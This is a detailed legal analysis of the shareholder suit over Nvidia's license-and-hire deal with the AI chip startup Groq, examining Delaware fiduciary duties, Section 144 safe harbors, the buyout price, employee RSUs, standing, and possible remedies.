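Vice Chancellor Will faced a more dramatic version of the same conflict in *Shafi v. Chien*, decided in March 2025. Get Together Inc. ran a social media app, and press reports said some of its users were bots. Reynolds's *Chancery lets suit over who caused Get Together Inc.'s break-up continue* reports that three of the company's six directors represented venture firms. The founders alleged that these directors replaced the chief executive and shut the company down so that their firms could claim its $40 million in cash. Nothing was left for common shareholders. Will let most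 of the claims proceed, but noted that the evidence might later support the investors' account that the founders had hidden serious problems when they raised the money.

These cases show that Will is prepared to question directors whose funds gain at common shareholders' expense. But the conflict in those cases arose because preferred shareholders had the right to be paid first. At Groq, the license fee was several times what investors had put in, so both the funds and the engineers who held common stock stood to gain from a higher fee.

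That alignment could be a defense even under entire fairness, the strictest standard. In February 2025 the Court of Chancery applied that standard to a merger involving the training company Skillsoft and still dismissed the case, because the controlling shareholder's interests matched those of common shareholders, according to Young Conaway's *Delaware Corporate Law Update* (2025).

The plaintiffs therefore need to show that the funds got something other shareholders did not. They point to the funds' warrants and other special rights in Groq LLC. An investor that expected to own more of the remaining company might have cared less about the license fee, and would have had a clear reason to want a low price in the later buyout.

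The date the funds learned of these benefits could matter a great deal. In the Whole Earth case, Will dismissed the claims against a director who worked for the colleague with the secret consulting agreement, because the complaint gave no reason to think the director knew about the agreement. If Groq's fund directors first discussed the warrants and financing in 2026, these could hardly have influenced their votes in December.

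The number of directors with conflicts also matters. Suppose Groq had seven directors: Ross, four from the funds and two with no connection to either. If the funds had already been promised special terms in the new company, five of the seven had a conflict, and entire fairness would probably apply. Without such a promise, only Ross had one. In a case over Amazon's purchase of another startup, the robotaxi company Zoox, a Delaware judge found in June 2025 that common shareholders had adequately alleged breaches by more than half of Zoox's directors and let the case proceed, according to Mealey's' *Judge Allows Shareholder Claims That Directors Breached Duty To Continue* (2025).

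### No committee, fairness opinion or market check

According to the National Law Review summary, the plaintiffs allege that Groq's board did not form an independent committee, obtain a fairness opinion or conduct a meaningful market check before signing. A fairness opinion is a letter, usually from an investment bank, stating that a price is fair from a financial point of view. A market check is a search for other buyers.

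Delaware law doesn't require an auction or an outside valuation for every sale. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving a sale after a two-hour meeting with almost no information about the company's value, but it said they had not been required to get an outside valuation. Later decisions allow a board to skip an auction if it has reliable evidence that the price is good.

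Lyondell's directors agreed within a week to sell the company for $13 billion, well above its market price, without holding an auction. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for them. Groq's directors could make a similar argument. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier, and Nvidia was offering $17 billion for a license. If Nvidia had set a short deadline, looking for other buyers might have put that offer at risk.

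Lyondell, however, announced its sale months before it closed, so another company had time to make a better offer, and shareholders then voted on it. Lawyers call this a passive market check. Nvidia and Groq closed their deal the day they announced it, which left no time for either. License-and-hire deals are attractive because they close quickly, but that speed also removes one of the usual ways to show that the price was the best available.

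The board's later search for a buyer doesn't make up for this, because it covered only the remaining business. The plaintiffs would still need some reason to think another company could have offered more in December. Few companies could pay $17 billion for an AI chip design, and those that could might also have faced antitrust concerns.

### Section 144's safe harbors

Since the 2025 amendments, Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law has protected some conflicted deals from both damages and court orders. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* (2026). It rejected arguments that they unconstitutionally took power away from the Court of Chancery and wiped out existing claims, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* explains. The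 Groq plaintiffs therefore have little chance of avoiding the amendments by challenging their validity.

When the conflict involves directors or officers, the deal is safe if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Directors without a conflict approve it, knowing the important facts, in good faith and without gross negligence.
- Shareholders without a conflict approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
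- The deal is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

Board approval would be the natural defense for the license. If most of Groq's directors had no conflict, they could approve the deal without a committee. If most had a conflict, the statute requires approval or a recommendation from a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. The plaintiffs say there was no such committee, so this defense could depend on how many directors had a conflict.

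The section covers deals between a corporation and another company in which one of the corporation's directors or officers has a financial interest. To bring the license within it, the defendants would probably also have to make the awkward argument that Ross's future job and stock gave Ross such an interest in Nvidia.

The law gives directors of listed companies extra protection if their boards have found them independent under stock exchange rules. Plaintiffs then need "substantial and particularized facts" to show a conflict. Groq was private, so its directors get only the ordinary presumption of independence. At any company, however, a director's being put on the board by a fund is not by itself evidence of a conflict.

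Whole Earth's directors lost the protection of Section 144, at least for now, even though they had formed a committee, hired a bank and contacted other bidders, steps that Groq's directors allegedly skipped. The chief executive had secretly sent confidential information to a firm run by his father, who was trying to buy the company. The board learned of the leak and later let the chief executive see confidential material again. Will found it reasonably conceivable that this was gross negligence, meaning reckless indifference.

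Gross negligence is a difficult standard for the Groq plaintiffs to meet. Will rejected the argument that Revlon's test should decide whether a board qualifies for the safe harbor, but in a sale of control the judge still asks whether directors were grossly negligent in seeking the best price. The board may have been careless, but not reckless, in skipping a fairness opinion on an offer far above a recent valuation. A stronger claim would be that the board approved the deal without learning what Ross and Madra would receive or how much tax Groq would owe.

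The vote that Globes reported could help the directors here even if it came too late for Section 271. Shareholders can ratify a director's or officer's conflict after the deal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). The vote must be informed and uncoerced, and only disinterested shareholders' votes count. Whole Earth's shareholders overwhelmingly approved the company's sale, but Will set that vote aside for now because the company had told them, apparently incorrectly, that the conflicted executive received no information about the sale process. If Groq held a late vote, the judge would therefore want to know what it told shareholders about the job talks and the benefits to the funds. She might also find coercion if shareholders had to vote yes to receive their money.

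### Directors who were only careless

Most startup charters include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. It does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. The published summaries of the complaint don't describe Groq's charter, but if it has a standard clause, the court may dismiss some directors from the case early, even if the board handled the deal carelessly.

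That happened in the Whole Earth case. The buyer paid $4.875 a share, about half the $9.73 estimate in the leaked valuation report, and Will thought the plaintiff had adequately alleged gross negligence. But she dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors because the complaint didn't support a claim of disloyalty or bad faith. Of the directors, only the chief executive and the one with the consulting agreement remained in the case.

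The same rule applies under Revlon. In a sale, a director without a conflict acts in bad faith by "knowingly and completely" failing to seek the best price, and Groq's directors can point to the $17 billion as evidence that they sought it. Establishing that Revlon applies would therefore help the plaintiffs less against independent directors than it first appears.

The plaintiffs also have to say what each director did. In June 2026 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick dismissed a $700 million suit over the biotechnology company Aurion partly because it accused the directors as a group, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery dismisses $700 million derivative suit*. McCormick also accepted that investors and the directors they appoint may oppose a transaction that would weaken their rights. Groq's fund directors can cite that ruling to defend their interest in keeping control, but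 it would help them less in defending the price Groq paid to buy out everyone else.

Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022 Delaware has let charters excuse senior officers from damages for carelessness, but only when shareholders sue for harm to themselves, not when they sue on the company's behalf. Madra, and Ross for what he did as chief executive, could therefore remain exposed to a gross negligence claim that an independent director would escape.

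### Whether the license was fair

If entire fairness applied to the December license, the defendants would have to justify both how they made the deal and what Groq received. Delaware judges look at who started the transaction, when it happened, how the parties structured and negotiated it, and what directors and shareholders knew. If their allegations are true, the plaintiffs have a substantial case on those points because two executives negotiated with their future employer, nobody independent took over the talks, and shareholders learned of the deal after the company had signed it.

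Price is the defendants' best argument. Even after the tax that the plaintiffs complain about, the fee left shareholders with nearly twice Groq's September valuation, and they still owned the remaining business. Professional investors had put $750 million into the company at that valuation, so it was not just the board's own figure.

But that round set the price of a small stake in a company that would go on developing its own chips. A buyer that wants the whole business usually pays more. Nvidia could also sell Groq's technology to its own customers, and the plaintiffs say the payout did not reflect such benefits, according to Tom's Hardware. When Delaware courts calculate the fair value of shares in an appraisal, they leave out gains from the deal itself. If Will measured a fair price the same way, Nvidia's extra benefits would add little to it.

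They would matter more under Revlon, because even if the price was fair, a good negotiator might have gotten a better one by persuading Nvidia to share them. If the board could have raised the fee by 10%, Groq would have received another $1.7 billion, or about $1.3 billion after tax.

Trados's directors won despite an unfair process because their price was fair, and Groq's directors may hope for the same result. They can't argue, as Trados's directors did, that the common stock was worthless, but they can point to a large premium over a recent valuation. That is good evidence of a fair price unless the plaintiffs find a better offer or signs that Nvidia was willing to pay shareholders more. But judges consider process and price together, and may trust a price less if no independent person negotiated it.

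### Whether the buyout was fair

The 2026 buyout of Groq's smaller shareholders involves a more direct conflict of interest than the December deal. A higher fee in December benefited everyone who owned Groq shares, whereas paying departing shareholders less in the buyout benefited those who stayed, including funds linked to the board.

Section 144 may also subject the deal to its stricter rules for "going private" transactions. At a company like Groq, that term means a transaction that eliminates substantially all of the stock held by disinterested shareholders, according to Mayer Brown's *Summary Table* (2025). The rules protect such a deal only if an independent committee and a majority of the disinterested shareholders who vote both approve it, or if it is fair. A vote held afterward can't cure the conflict. The defendants could therefore have to prove the buyout was fair unless they put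 both protections in place beforehand.

These rules apply only if a controlling shareholder, or a group of investors acting as one, was behind the transaction. An investor can qualify as controlling with a majority of the votes, or with at least a third of them and enough influence to run the company. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that several funds had agreed to act together, which can be hard. In a 2019 case about the medical-device company IDEV, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat three venture firms as a control group even though they owned about 60% of the stock and had signed a voting agreement. Groq's funds could argue that they too were separate investors whose interests happened to coincide.

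The plaintiffs could still get entire fairness review without proving there was a control group if most of the directors who approved the buyout expected their funds to benefit. By then, those benefits were no longer speculative. Disruptive and Infinitum led the June fundraising, and each had its top executive on Groq's board.

Delaware courts normally value shares as a portion of a working business, with no discount for small holdings. A valuation method that gave Groq little or no value as a working business would therefore need a strong explanation. The defendants would probably rely on the failed search for a buyer, and the plaintiffs on the August valuation.

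The buyout claim is legally stronger than the claim about the license, but it probably involves less money. The August valuation, minus the new investment, implies that the remaining business was worth $2.5 billion. At that value, shareholders who owned 10% of it could have lost at most $250 million. The plaintiffs put the tax cost of the license alone at about $3.5 billion.

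## Whether pay for the departing team belonged to all shareholders

The plaintiffs argue that Nvidia used part of the $3 billion in stock to buy something Groq had built, a team of engineers who already worked together on the chip, rather than to pay employees. They say that part therefore belonged to all Groq shareholders. But companies that buy startups routinely pay key employees extra, and Groq's engineers were free to leave. The theory is strongest for the stock given to the few executives who helped negotiate the license and much weaker for the stock given to everyone else.

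### The argument over the $3 billion

An employer normally pays an engineer for future work, but the plaintiffs say Nvidia also got a working organization of a few hundred people. Groq had spent nine years finding these engineers and teaching them to design an unusual chip and write software for it, and a competitor would have needed years to assemble a similar group. According to Mogin Law's National Law Review article, the plaintiffs contend that "at least some" of the RSUs were payment for this organization. They don't appear to claim the whole $3 billion.

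Serebrin and Rubin left Groq before the deal but kept their shares, according to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC and Financial Times reports. They had helped build the team, but only people who moved to Nvidia received the RSUs.

Bloomberg Opinion columnist Matt Levine accepts that the deal looks like a merger in substance, but he is less convinced that outside shareholders lost out, because executives and other important employees often get extra pay in ordinary mergers too. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face supports his point, since up to about 8% of the price is for keeping employees. Groq's proportion was nearly twice as large, at 15%, but the arrangement was of the same kind.

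Levine's objection also shows a gap in the plaintiffs' case. Even if Vice Chancellor Will decides that the deal was really a sale, shareholders would not automatically be entitled to the RSUs, because a buyer in an ordinary sale can also pay employees to stay.

Mogin Law agrees that paying employees to join a buyer isn't suspicious in itself, but says the complaint alleges much more than unequal pay, including conflicted negotiators, a needless tax bill, cancelled employee options and a cheap buyout. That is a fair defense of the lawsuit as a whole, but most of those allegations could be true even if all $3 billion was ordinary pay. The allegation that bears directly on the RSUs is that Ross and other senior employees accepted less for their Groq shares in return for separate payment from Nvidia. If they did, part of the price of Groq went to them as pay.

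The defendants can answer that the license fee already included money for the team. As Dubin notes, Nvidia disclosed the $17 billion as the price of both the license and the hiring, so giving shareholders some of the RSUs as well could pay them twice.

*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a different pattern in earlier license-and-hire deals. The founders and engineers who move often get most of the benefit, while the license fee gives investors something and so protects the board from investors' legal claims. As evidence, Hutchinson cites a Wall Street Journal report that AI staff at Google didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI. If fees like these are largely a payment for losing the team, Groq's shareholders did unusually well, because 85% of Nvidia's money went through the company.

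### What the engineers' freedom to leave was worth

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, and in 2008 the state's Supreme Court declined to make an exception for narrow ones. So Nvidia could have offered a job to any engineer at Groq's California offices without Groq's permission, and Groq had no right to any of the pay an engineer could earn by changing jobs.

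Engineers at startups often chose to sell the company instead of quitting. Founders wanted to keep investors content, and they gained more prestige from selling a startup than from leaving it, according to research by Coyle and Polsky that Hutchinson cites. Selling also had a tax advantage that RSUs lack, because the money engineers received for their shares counted as capital gains instead of wages.

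Freedom to leave also has limits, especially for executives. In a 1966 California case, the president of the law-book publisher Bancroft-Whitney secretly helped a competitor recruit the publisher's employees. The state's Supreme Court held that he breached a duty to the company and that the competitor was liable too. Delaware law, which governs the duties of Groq's officers, also requires them to be loyal while they remain in office. A single engineer could resign without the board's consent, but Ross and Madra needed it to arrange for most of the company to join a competitor.

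That consent belonged to Groq, and Inflection's deal gives a rough idea of its price. Microsoft paid $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue, or around $430,000 for each of about 70 employees. At that rate, a release covering 400 Groq employees would have been worth about $170 million. Scaling by the license fee instead gives about $800 million. Neither estimate is reliable, because Microsoft and Inflection could choose how to divide one payment between the license and the release. But both are far below $3 billion, and Nvidia may already have paid for Groq's release as part of the $17 billion.

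The plaintiffs could argue that this undervalues the combination. Nvidia needed both the engineers, to develop the chip, and the license, to use Groq's design lawfully. Suppose the license alone was worth $5 billion to Nvidia, the engineers alone $2 billion, and the two together $20 billion. The other $13 billion exists only if both Groq and the engineers agree to the deal. If they split it equally, Groq gets $11.5 billion and the engineers get $8.5 billion.

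These numbers are invented, but they show why the value of keeping a team together doesn't automatically belong to shareholders. The engineers could have refused to move, which gave them something to bargain with. But Ross and Madra were officers, and their duty of loyalty barred them from using the company's bargaining power to get themselves a better offer.

### How to tell pay from price

Whether the pay belonged to all shareholders depends mostly on what recipients had to do to keep their stock, how much Nvidia would have paid similar people, who set the size of the pool, and whether the recipients negotiated the license.

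Stock that an engineer loses by leaving Nvidia after six months looks like pay for staying. Slow vesting was one of the few ways Nvidia could keep Groq's engineers from leaving for another chipmaker. California lets a person who sells all their shares in a business promise the buyer not to compete, but Nvidia bought no shares from the engineers, so it could not get that promise from them.

California allows a similar promise when a company sells substantially all of its operating assets together with its goodwill. If Nvidia's contracts with Ross or other shareholders relied on that exception, the plaintiffs would have strong evidence that Nvidia regarded the deal as a sale.

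Some of the stock replaced departing employees' unvested Groq shares, at the $20 billion valuation that Axios reported. Buyers often make the same exchange in ordinary mergers, and it doesn't necessarily take anything from other shareholders. But if the $3 billion in RSUs only replaced unvested shares, the recipients' unvested stakes must have totaled 15% of Groq ($3 billion out of $20 billion).

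$3 billion would be a lot of unvested stock. Startups commonly set aside about 10% to 20% of their shares for employees, and at a nine-year-old company much of that stock would already have vested. About 50 employees also received cash for their unvested shares, so those shares did not need replacing. Unless Groq had recently made very large grants, some of the $3 billion was probably new money for joining Nvidia.

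The cash for those 50 people can't have been part of the $3 billion, which was all stock. If Groq paid it out of the license fee, the other shareholders helped pay for the faster vesting.

Market pay is harder to establish. The average award is $7.5 million across 400 employees, but it would be $15 million if the pool went only to the 200 engineers in the complaint. In *The Perfect AI Startup*, Levine (2025) guessed offhand that AI researchers at the big labs were worth at least $10 million each, which makes the Groq average seem less extraordinary, though the guess was about people who develop AI models, not chip designers. A better comparison would be Nvidia's offers to equally experienced chip engineers who joined on their own.

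An average can also hide a few very large awards. If ten executives had received $100 million each, the other 390 employees would have averaged about $5 million. The smaller awards might be ordinary recruitment pay even if the larger ones were not.

The most important fact may be how Nvidia and Groq settled on the $3 billion in RSUs. If Nvidia first agreed to pay $17 billion for the license and then decided by itself how much it would take to hire the engineers, Groq's board had nothing to divert. But if Nvidia offered $20 billion in total and let Groq's negotiators divide it, each dollar they put into RSUs reduced the license fee. The round total suggests a single budget, though it could be a coincidence. Drafts of the deal in which the fee fell as the RSU pool grew would be much better evidence.

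### What moving $1 billion does to a 1% shareholder

Suppose Nvidia was willing to spend $20 billion in total, and the negotiators moved $1 billion of it from the license fee to the RSUs. The table shows the effect on an outside investor who owned 1% of Groq and received no RSUs, assuming Groq paid the full 21% federal tax and distributed the rest of the fee.

| Outside investor's 1% | $18 billion fee, $2 billion in RSUs | $17 billion fee, $3 billion in RSUs | Change |
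|---|---|---|---|
| Before corporate tax | $180.0 million | $170.0 million | −$10.0 million |
| After corporate tax | $142.2 million | $134.3 million | −$7.9 million |

Shareholders together lose $790 million after corporate tax, while the employees gain $1 billion before their own tax. If the $3 billion had all gone into the license fee instead, the 1% investor would have received another $23.7 million. That is an upper limit, because Nvidia would still have had to pay the engineers something to move.

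An executive's interests would have differed from other shareholders' if the additional RSUs were worth more to the executive after tax than the lost distributions. By the same calculation, an executive who owned 10% of Groq would lose $79 million in distributions from the shift. At the top federal rates of 20% on long-term gains and 37% on wages, that executive would need more than about $100 million of the additional RSUs to gain overall. An executive who owned 1% would need more than about $10 million.

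An executive therefore gained from moving money into the pool if their share of the pool was larger than their stake in Groq. Ross's stake and award are not public. If Ross owned 10% of the company and received 5% of the pool, a higher license fee would have paid Ross more. If Ross owned 5% and received 10%, the plaintiffs would have a strong argument that Ross had a reason to favor the RSUs.

### What the Zoox ruling adds

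Amazon's $1.3 billion purchase of Zoox in 2020 raised similar questions about pay for executives and employees. In *Wei v. Levinson* (2025), Chancellor McCormick let common shareholders pursue claims against the managers who negotiated the sale, but did not decide that employees' pay belonged to shareholders.

Before the sale, Zoox's board created a bonus plan that would give employees up to 15% of the first $1 billion of proceeds, or $150 million. The chief financial officer had proposed taking the money from lenders and preferred shareholders, so that common shareholders would contribute nothing. McCormick noted that an earlier Delaware decision had suggested such an arrangement would be acceptable.

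But the preferred shareholders never approved the plan. Once Amazon's offer was high enough to leave something for common shareholders, Zoox's directors argued for weeks about who should pay. Chief executive Aicha Evans, technology chief Jesse Levinson and the chief financial officer proposed at one point that common shareholders cover 80%. The board had formed a committee of independent directors but gave it no specific powers, and the committee never decided who should pay. Amazon ended the dispute by offering to pay 30%. Preferred shareholders paid 45% and common shareholders paid 25%, or up to $37.5 million.

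Evans and Levinson also had personal reasons to favor Amazon. Evans was to receive $8 million in Amazon RSUs and a bonus of about $3.4 million, compared with a salary of $800,000. Levinson was to receive $5 million in RSUs, compared with a salary of $300,000. During the negotiations, Evans told Amazon that the two would use "every ounce of political capital" to make investors accept an offer that covered the preferred shareholders' claims.

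McCormick found it reasonable to infer that benefits of this size had influenced both managers. She also allowed claims against three directors from investment funds and a fourth director who had lent Zoox money. She dismissed the claims over the sale process against two other directors and the general counsel, as well as the claim that Amazon had helped the directors breach their duties. Amazon had more than doubled its first offer and agreed to pay part of the bonuses, which did not look like an attempt to exploit the board's conflicts. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so McCormick did not find that anyone had broken the law.

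The ruling helps the Groq plaintiffs establish that Ross and Madra had a conflict. They can do so by comparing the Nvidia awards with the executives' Groq salaries, without identifying a rival bidder. The Zoox defendants had argued that shareholders must show another buyer could have paid more, but McCormick said a conflict was enough at that stage to decide which standard of review applied.

It helps them much less in claiming the RSUs themselves. McCormick treated the Amazon stock as a reason to doubt the managers' loyalty, not as money that belonged to shareholders. The employee bonuses were different because some of that money plainly came from common shareholders' part of the sale price. In the Groq deal, Nvidia issued the stock directly, so the plaintiffs first have to show that Nvidia would otherwise have paid some of that value to Groq.

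Zoox was also running out of cash. The defendants in that case argued that a job with the buyer creates a conflict only if an executive needs the deal to stay employed or would get a materially better job. McCormick did not decide whether that was the law, because Zoox's managers might well have lost their jobs without a sale. Groq had raised $750 million three months before its deal, so Ross's job was probably safe. If Vice Chancellor Will adopted the Zoox defendants' test, the plaintiffs would have to show that Nvidia's offer was materially better than staying at Groq.

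## Who can sue, who can be held liable and what a court could order

Vice Chancellor Will could dismiss much of the case without deciding whether the Nvidia deal was really a sale. Rutz describes Serebrin and Rubin as former stockholders, and people who no longer own shares can usually sue only for harm to themselves, not for harm to the company. Their safest claim is therefore that the buyout price was too low. Nvidia would be the hardest party to hold liable, even though it got the technology and the engineers.

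### Direct and derivative claims

A shareholder who wins a direct claim keeps the money. In a derivative claim, the shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and the money goes to the company. Delaware judges classify a claim by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery, a test from the 2004 case *Tooley*. If shareholders can't win without showing that the company was injured, the claim is derivative.

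The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this test in the Clutter case. The claim about the missing vote was direct, because the right to vote belonged to the shareholders. The claim that Clutter's directors had let its assets go too cheaply was derivative, because the company lost the assets and the investors lost money only through the lower value of their shares.

| Part of the Groq complaint | Who suffered the harm | Probable type of claim |
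|---|---|---|
| No advance vote on the license | Shareholders, who lost their say | Direct |
| License fee too low | Groq, which received the fee | Derivative |
| About $3.5 billion in extra tax | Groq, which owed the tax | Derivative |
| Buyout price too low | Shareholders, who lost their stakes | Direct |

The plaintiffs' best hope of having the two middle claims treated as direct is *Parnes v. Bally*, a 1999 Delaware Supreme Court case. A chief executive had allegedly demanded personal payments from anyone who wanted to buy the company. The court let a former shareholder sue directly because the suit challenged the fairness of the merger itself.

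Clutter's investors tried the same argument and failed, because a foreclosure isn't a merger and courts read *Parnes* narrowly. But Vice Chancellor Fioravanti also cited a ruling that had rejected the argument in a case where nobody had sold the company, taken control of it or diverted part of the price from minority shareholders. The Groq plaintiffs allege both a sale in substance and a diversion, since they say Ross and others took Nvidia stock in place of money that belonged to all shareholders. Their argument that the deal was really a sale may therefore also determine whether they can sue over the license fee.

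The tax claim is harder to fit under *Parnes*. The plaintiffs can argue that Nvidia would have paid them directly if it had bought their shares. But Groq owed the tax, so the loss is hard to describe as anything other than an injury to Groq.

Suppose the plaintiffs proved that Nvidia had underpaid for the license by $1 billion. If the claim were derivative, the $1 billion would normally go to Groq LLC, whose owners include the funds that allegedly profited from the deal. An engineer whom Groq had bought out would get none of it.

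### Why a buyout usually ends a derivative claim

Under *Lewis v. Anderson*, a 1984 Delaware Supreme Court decision, a shareholder must keep owning shares throughout a derivative lawsuit. Former owners have no stake in what the company recovers, so they have little reason to look after its interests. Delaware's LLC statute similarly lets only a current member, or someone who has taken over a member's economic interest, sue on an LLC's behalf.

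The rule can defeat a claim before a court considers its merits. In 2018 the power company TerraForm sold $650 million of new shares to its controlling shareholder, Brookfield, at a price that other investors called too low. They sued, but Brookfield bought them out in 2020. The next year the Delaware Supreme Court held that their claim was derivative, so they had lost the right to pursue it when they were bought out.

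One exception applies when the directors carried out the buyout fraudulently, merely to get rid of a derivative claim. Groq's directors could answer that they wanted a simpler ownership structure before raising new money, and nobody had yet sued when they cashed out the minority. The other exception covers a reorganization that leaves the same people owning the same business. Groq's conversion into an LLC might qualify on its own, but the cash-out doesn't.

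The plaintiffs have another way to recover some of the value of a lost derivative claim. A company's right to sue its own directors is an asset, and a buyout price that leaves it out may be too low. In cases involving Primedia in 2013 and Spectra Energy Partners in 2021, Delaware courts let former investors sue directly on that basis. The investors needed to show that the company had a viable claim, that it was large enough to matter to the price, and that the buyer wouldn't pursue it or pay for it.

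Suppose Groq had a $3.5 billion claim against its directors, with a 20% chance of success. The claim would be worth $700 million on paper, and shareholders who owned 10% of Groq should have received $70 million for it. Both figures are too high if the directors could never have paid $3.5 billion, which is likely. The directors who approved the buyout had little reason to include such a claim in the price, since some of them would have been defendants.

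### Asking the board to sue

Even a current shareholder can't go straight to court with a derivative claim. The board decides whether a company should sue, so the shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile.

Judges consider each director separately. A director can't fairly decide whether the company should sue if they personally benefited from the alleged wrongdoing, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone in either position. If at least half the directors fit that description, the shareholder doesn't need to ask the board to sue first. Judges assess the board in office when the shareholder sues, which in this case is Groq LLC's.

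Clutter's investors had to disqualify three of five directors but could disqualify no more than two. They alleged that the directors' funds had been promised a chance to buy back into the business after the foreclosure, but they didn't know who had bought in or whether anyone had made the offer beforehand. The Groq plaintiffs have firmer facts, because Groq itself announced that Disruptive and Infinitum led its June fundraising. They would still need to disqualify at least half of the LLC's board.

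None of this affects the direct claims, which need no demand and which former shareholders can bring as a class. Will would still have to decide who belongs in it. An engineer who moved to Nvidia with several million dollars in stock and an investor who put their payout back into the company both have different interests from an engineer who left Groq years ago.

Some shareholders may also have signed away part of their right to sue. Startup voting agreements often include a promise not to challenge a sale that the board and main investors approve. In a 2023 case involving the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, Vice Chancellor Laster held that such a promise can be enforceable, but not against claims that directors intentionally harmed the investors. To use such a promise, Groq's directors would have to argue that the deal was the kind of sale it covered, which they would presumably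 rather not do.

### Directors, officers and the remaining company

Groq's directors are the obvious defendants because they approved the license and the buyout. If they aren't liable for carelessness under the company's charter, the plaintiffs need evidence that each director was disloyal or acted in bad faith.

A large gap in price can sometimes be that evidence. GoDaddy, which sells website names, paid $850 million to settle an obligation it had valued at $175 million in its own accounts, and a Delaware judge found the difference glaring enough to suggest bad faith. Clutter's investors relied on that ruling when they compared a $1.2 billion valuation with the $60 million or less that Iron Mountain had paid. Fioravanti was unpersuaded because the valuation was a year old and Clutter had since run short of cash. Groq's $3.5 billion valuation came about eight weeks after the buyout, so it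 isn't stale in the same way, although it includes $1 billion of new money.

Officers can be held liable mainly for their part in the negotiations, and owning a large stake may not protect them. Mindbody's chief executive, Rick Stollmeyer, lost despite arguing that his shares aligned his interests with those of other shareholders. The trial judge found that he needed cash quickly, had waited eight days to tell the whole board that the eventual buyer, Vista, was interested, and had tipped Vista off about the sale roughly three weeks before its formal invitation to bid. His secrecy counted heavily against him, and the plaintiffs would need similar evidence about Ross or Madra.

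Groq LLC is a defendant for different reasons. A company doesn't owe fiduciary duties to its own shareholders, but a derivative suit must include the company on whose behalf it is brought. The LLC also inherited Groq, Inc.'s legal obligations in the conversion, so the court could order it to correct an invalid act or pay more for the shares it bought out. The LLC's current owners, including people who reinvested and had nothing to do with the December deal, would bear the cost.

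### The four funds

The plaintiffs accuse the four funds with ties to Groq's board of engineering the gap between the buyout price and the later valuation, according to Tom's Hardware, but haven't sued them. Shareholders may normally vote and invest in their own interest. They owe duties to other shareholders only if they control the company, alone or as a group.

Control is hard to prove without a majority of the votes. Iron Mountain owned 27% of Clutter, chose one of its directors and was the landlord for about 80% of its commercial leases, but Fioravanti found it wasn't a controller. It couldn't veto transactions or choose the managers, and nobody alleged it had used the leases as a threat. A Groq fund with one board seat and a minority stake would be in a similar position unless it had stronger rights or was acting with other funds.

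The plaintiffs could instead accuse the funds of aiding their representatives' breaches of duty. This is easier to allege against a fund than against an outside buyer, because the person running the fund may also be the director who committed the breach, and a court can attribute that person's knowledge to the fund. For example, Alex Davis both ran Disruptive and chaired Groq's board, so Disruptive could hardly say it didn't know how the board had set the buyout price. The plaintiffs may add the funds later if they find better evidence.

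### When a buyer is liable

Nvidia owed no duty to Groq's shareholders, so they would have to accuse it of aiding someone else's breach of duty. They would need to prove that a Groq director or officer owed them a duty and breached it, that Nvidia knowingly participated in the breach, and that the breach caused damage. Knowing participation is usually the hardest part to prove. The Delaware Supreme Court made it harder in two recent appeals, overturning awards against buyers in both, as Wechkin notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Continues to Narrow Aiding and Abetting Liability for Acquirers*.

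In the first, Vista had the right to review what Mindbody told its shareholders before they voted and a contractual duty to correct mistakes, but it didn't point out that the documents left out Stollmeyer's tips. The trial judge held that this silence made Vista a participant. In an opinion published by the Delaware Courts, the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "passive awareness" of a breach isn't enough. A buyer is liable only if it gives substantial help and knows both that the director or officer is breaching a duty and that its own conduct is legally improper. *Del. Justices Mostly Uphold Mindbody Merger Suit Ruling* (Perera, 2024) reports that Stollmeyer remained liable to shareholders, while Vista owed nothing.

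The second appeal involved much more aggressive bargaining. TransCanada offered $26 a share for Columbia Pipeline, then cut its offer to $25.50 in cash and threatened that if Columbia refused, it would announce that talks had ended. Columbia's chief executive wanted to retire, and the sale increased his retirement benefits by $17.9 million. The trial judge found that TransCanada should have known that Columbia's executives were breaching their duties, and ordered it to pay $199 million. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) reversed that judgment.

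To be liable for aiding and abetting, a buyer must therefore actually know about both the breach and its own wrongdoing, according to Linklaters' *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms High Standard for Finding Acquiror Aiding and Abetting*. It is no longer enough that the buyer should have known. Bookout, Larkin and Micheletti (2025) add in *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms Protection of Arm's-Length Bargaining* that the buyer must have actively assisted the wrongdoing. A buyer can still be liable if it conspires with the target's directors, or if it creates or exploits their conflicts of interest.

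The law firm Pillsbury explains the rule partly by noting that buyers usually know little about how a target's board works. That reason is weaker in a license-and-hire deal. Nvidia knew that Groq's negotiators had a personal interest because it was offering them jobs.

Knowledge of the conflict would not prove that Nvidia knew about a breach. Groq's board approved the deal, and Nvidia could reasonably assume that the directors had dealt with the conflict. The law on such deals was also unsettled, as the plaintiffs concede, so it is difficult to prove that Nvidia knew it was doing something wrong. The plaintiffs would probably need direct evidence, such as a message offering an executive more stock in return for a lower license fee.

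Future buyers can therefore bargain hard and make job offers without much risk of liability, especially if they tell the target's whole board what they are offering. They would have less protection if Will ruled that a license-and-hire deal can be a sale, because a buyer that then skipped the vote would find it harder to claim it hadn't known there was a problem.

### What the court could order

The plaintiffs want damages, disgorgement, rescission or rescissory damages, and a constructive trust, according to the National Law Review summary. Damages are the most practical of these remedies. Globes reports that the plaintiffs want the difference between what they received and the fair value of their shares. For the buyout, a judge could calculate that difference by valuing the remaining business.

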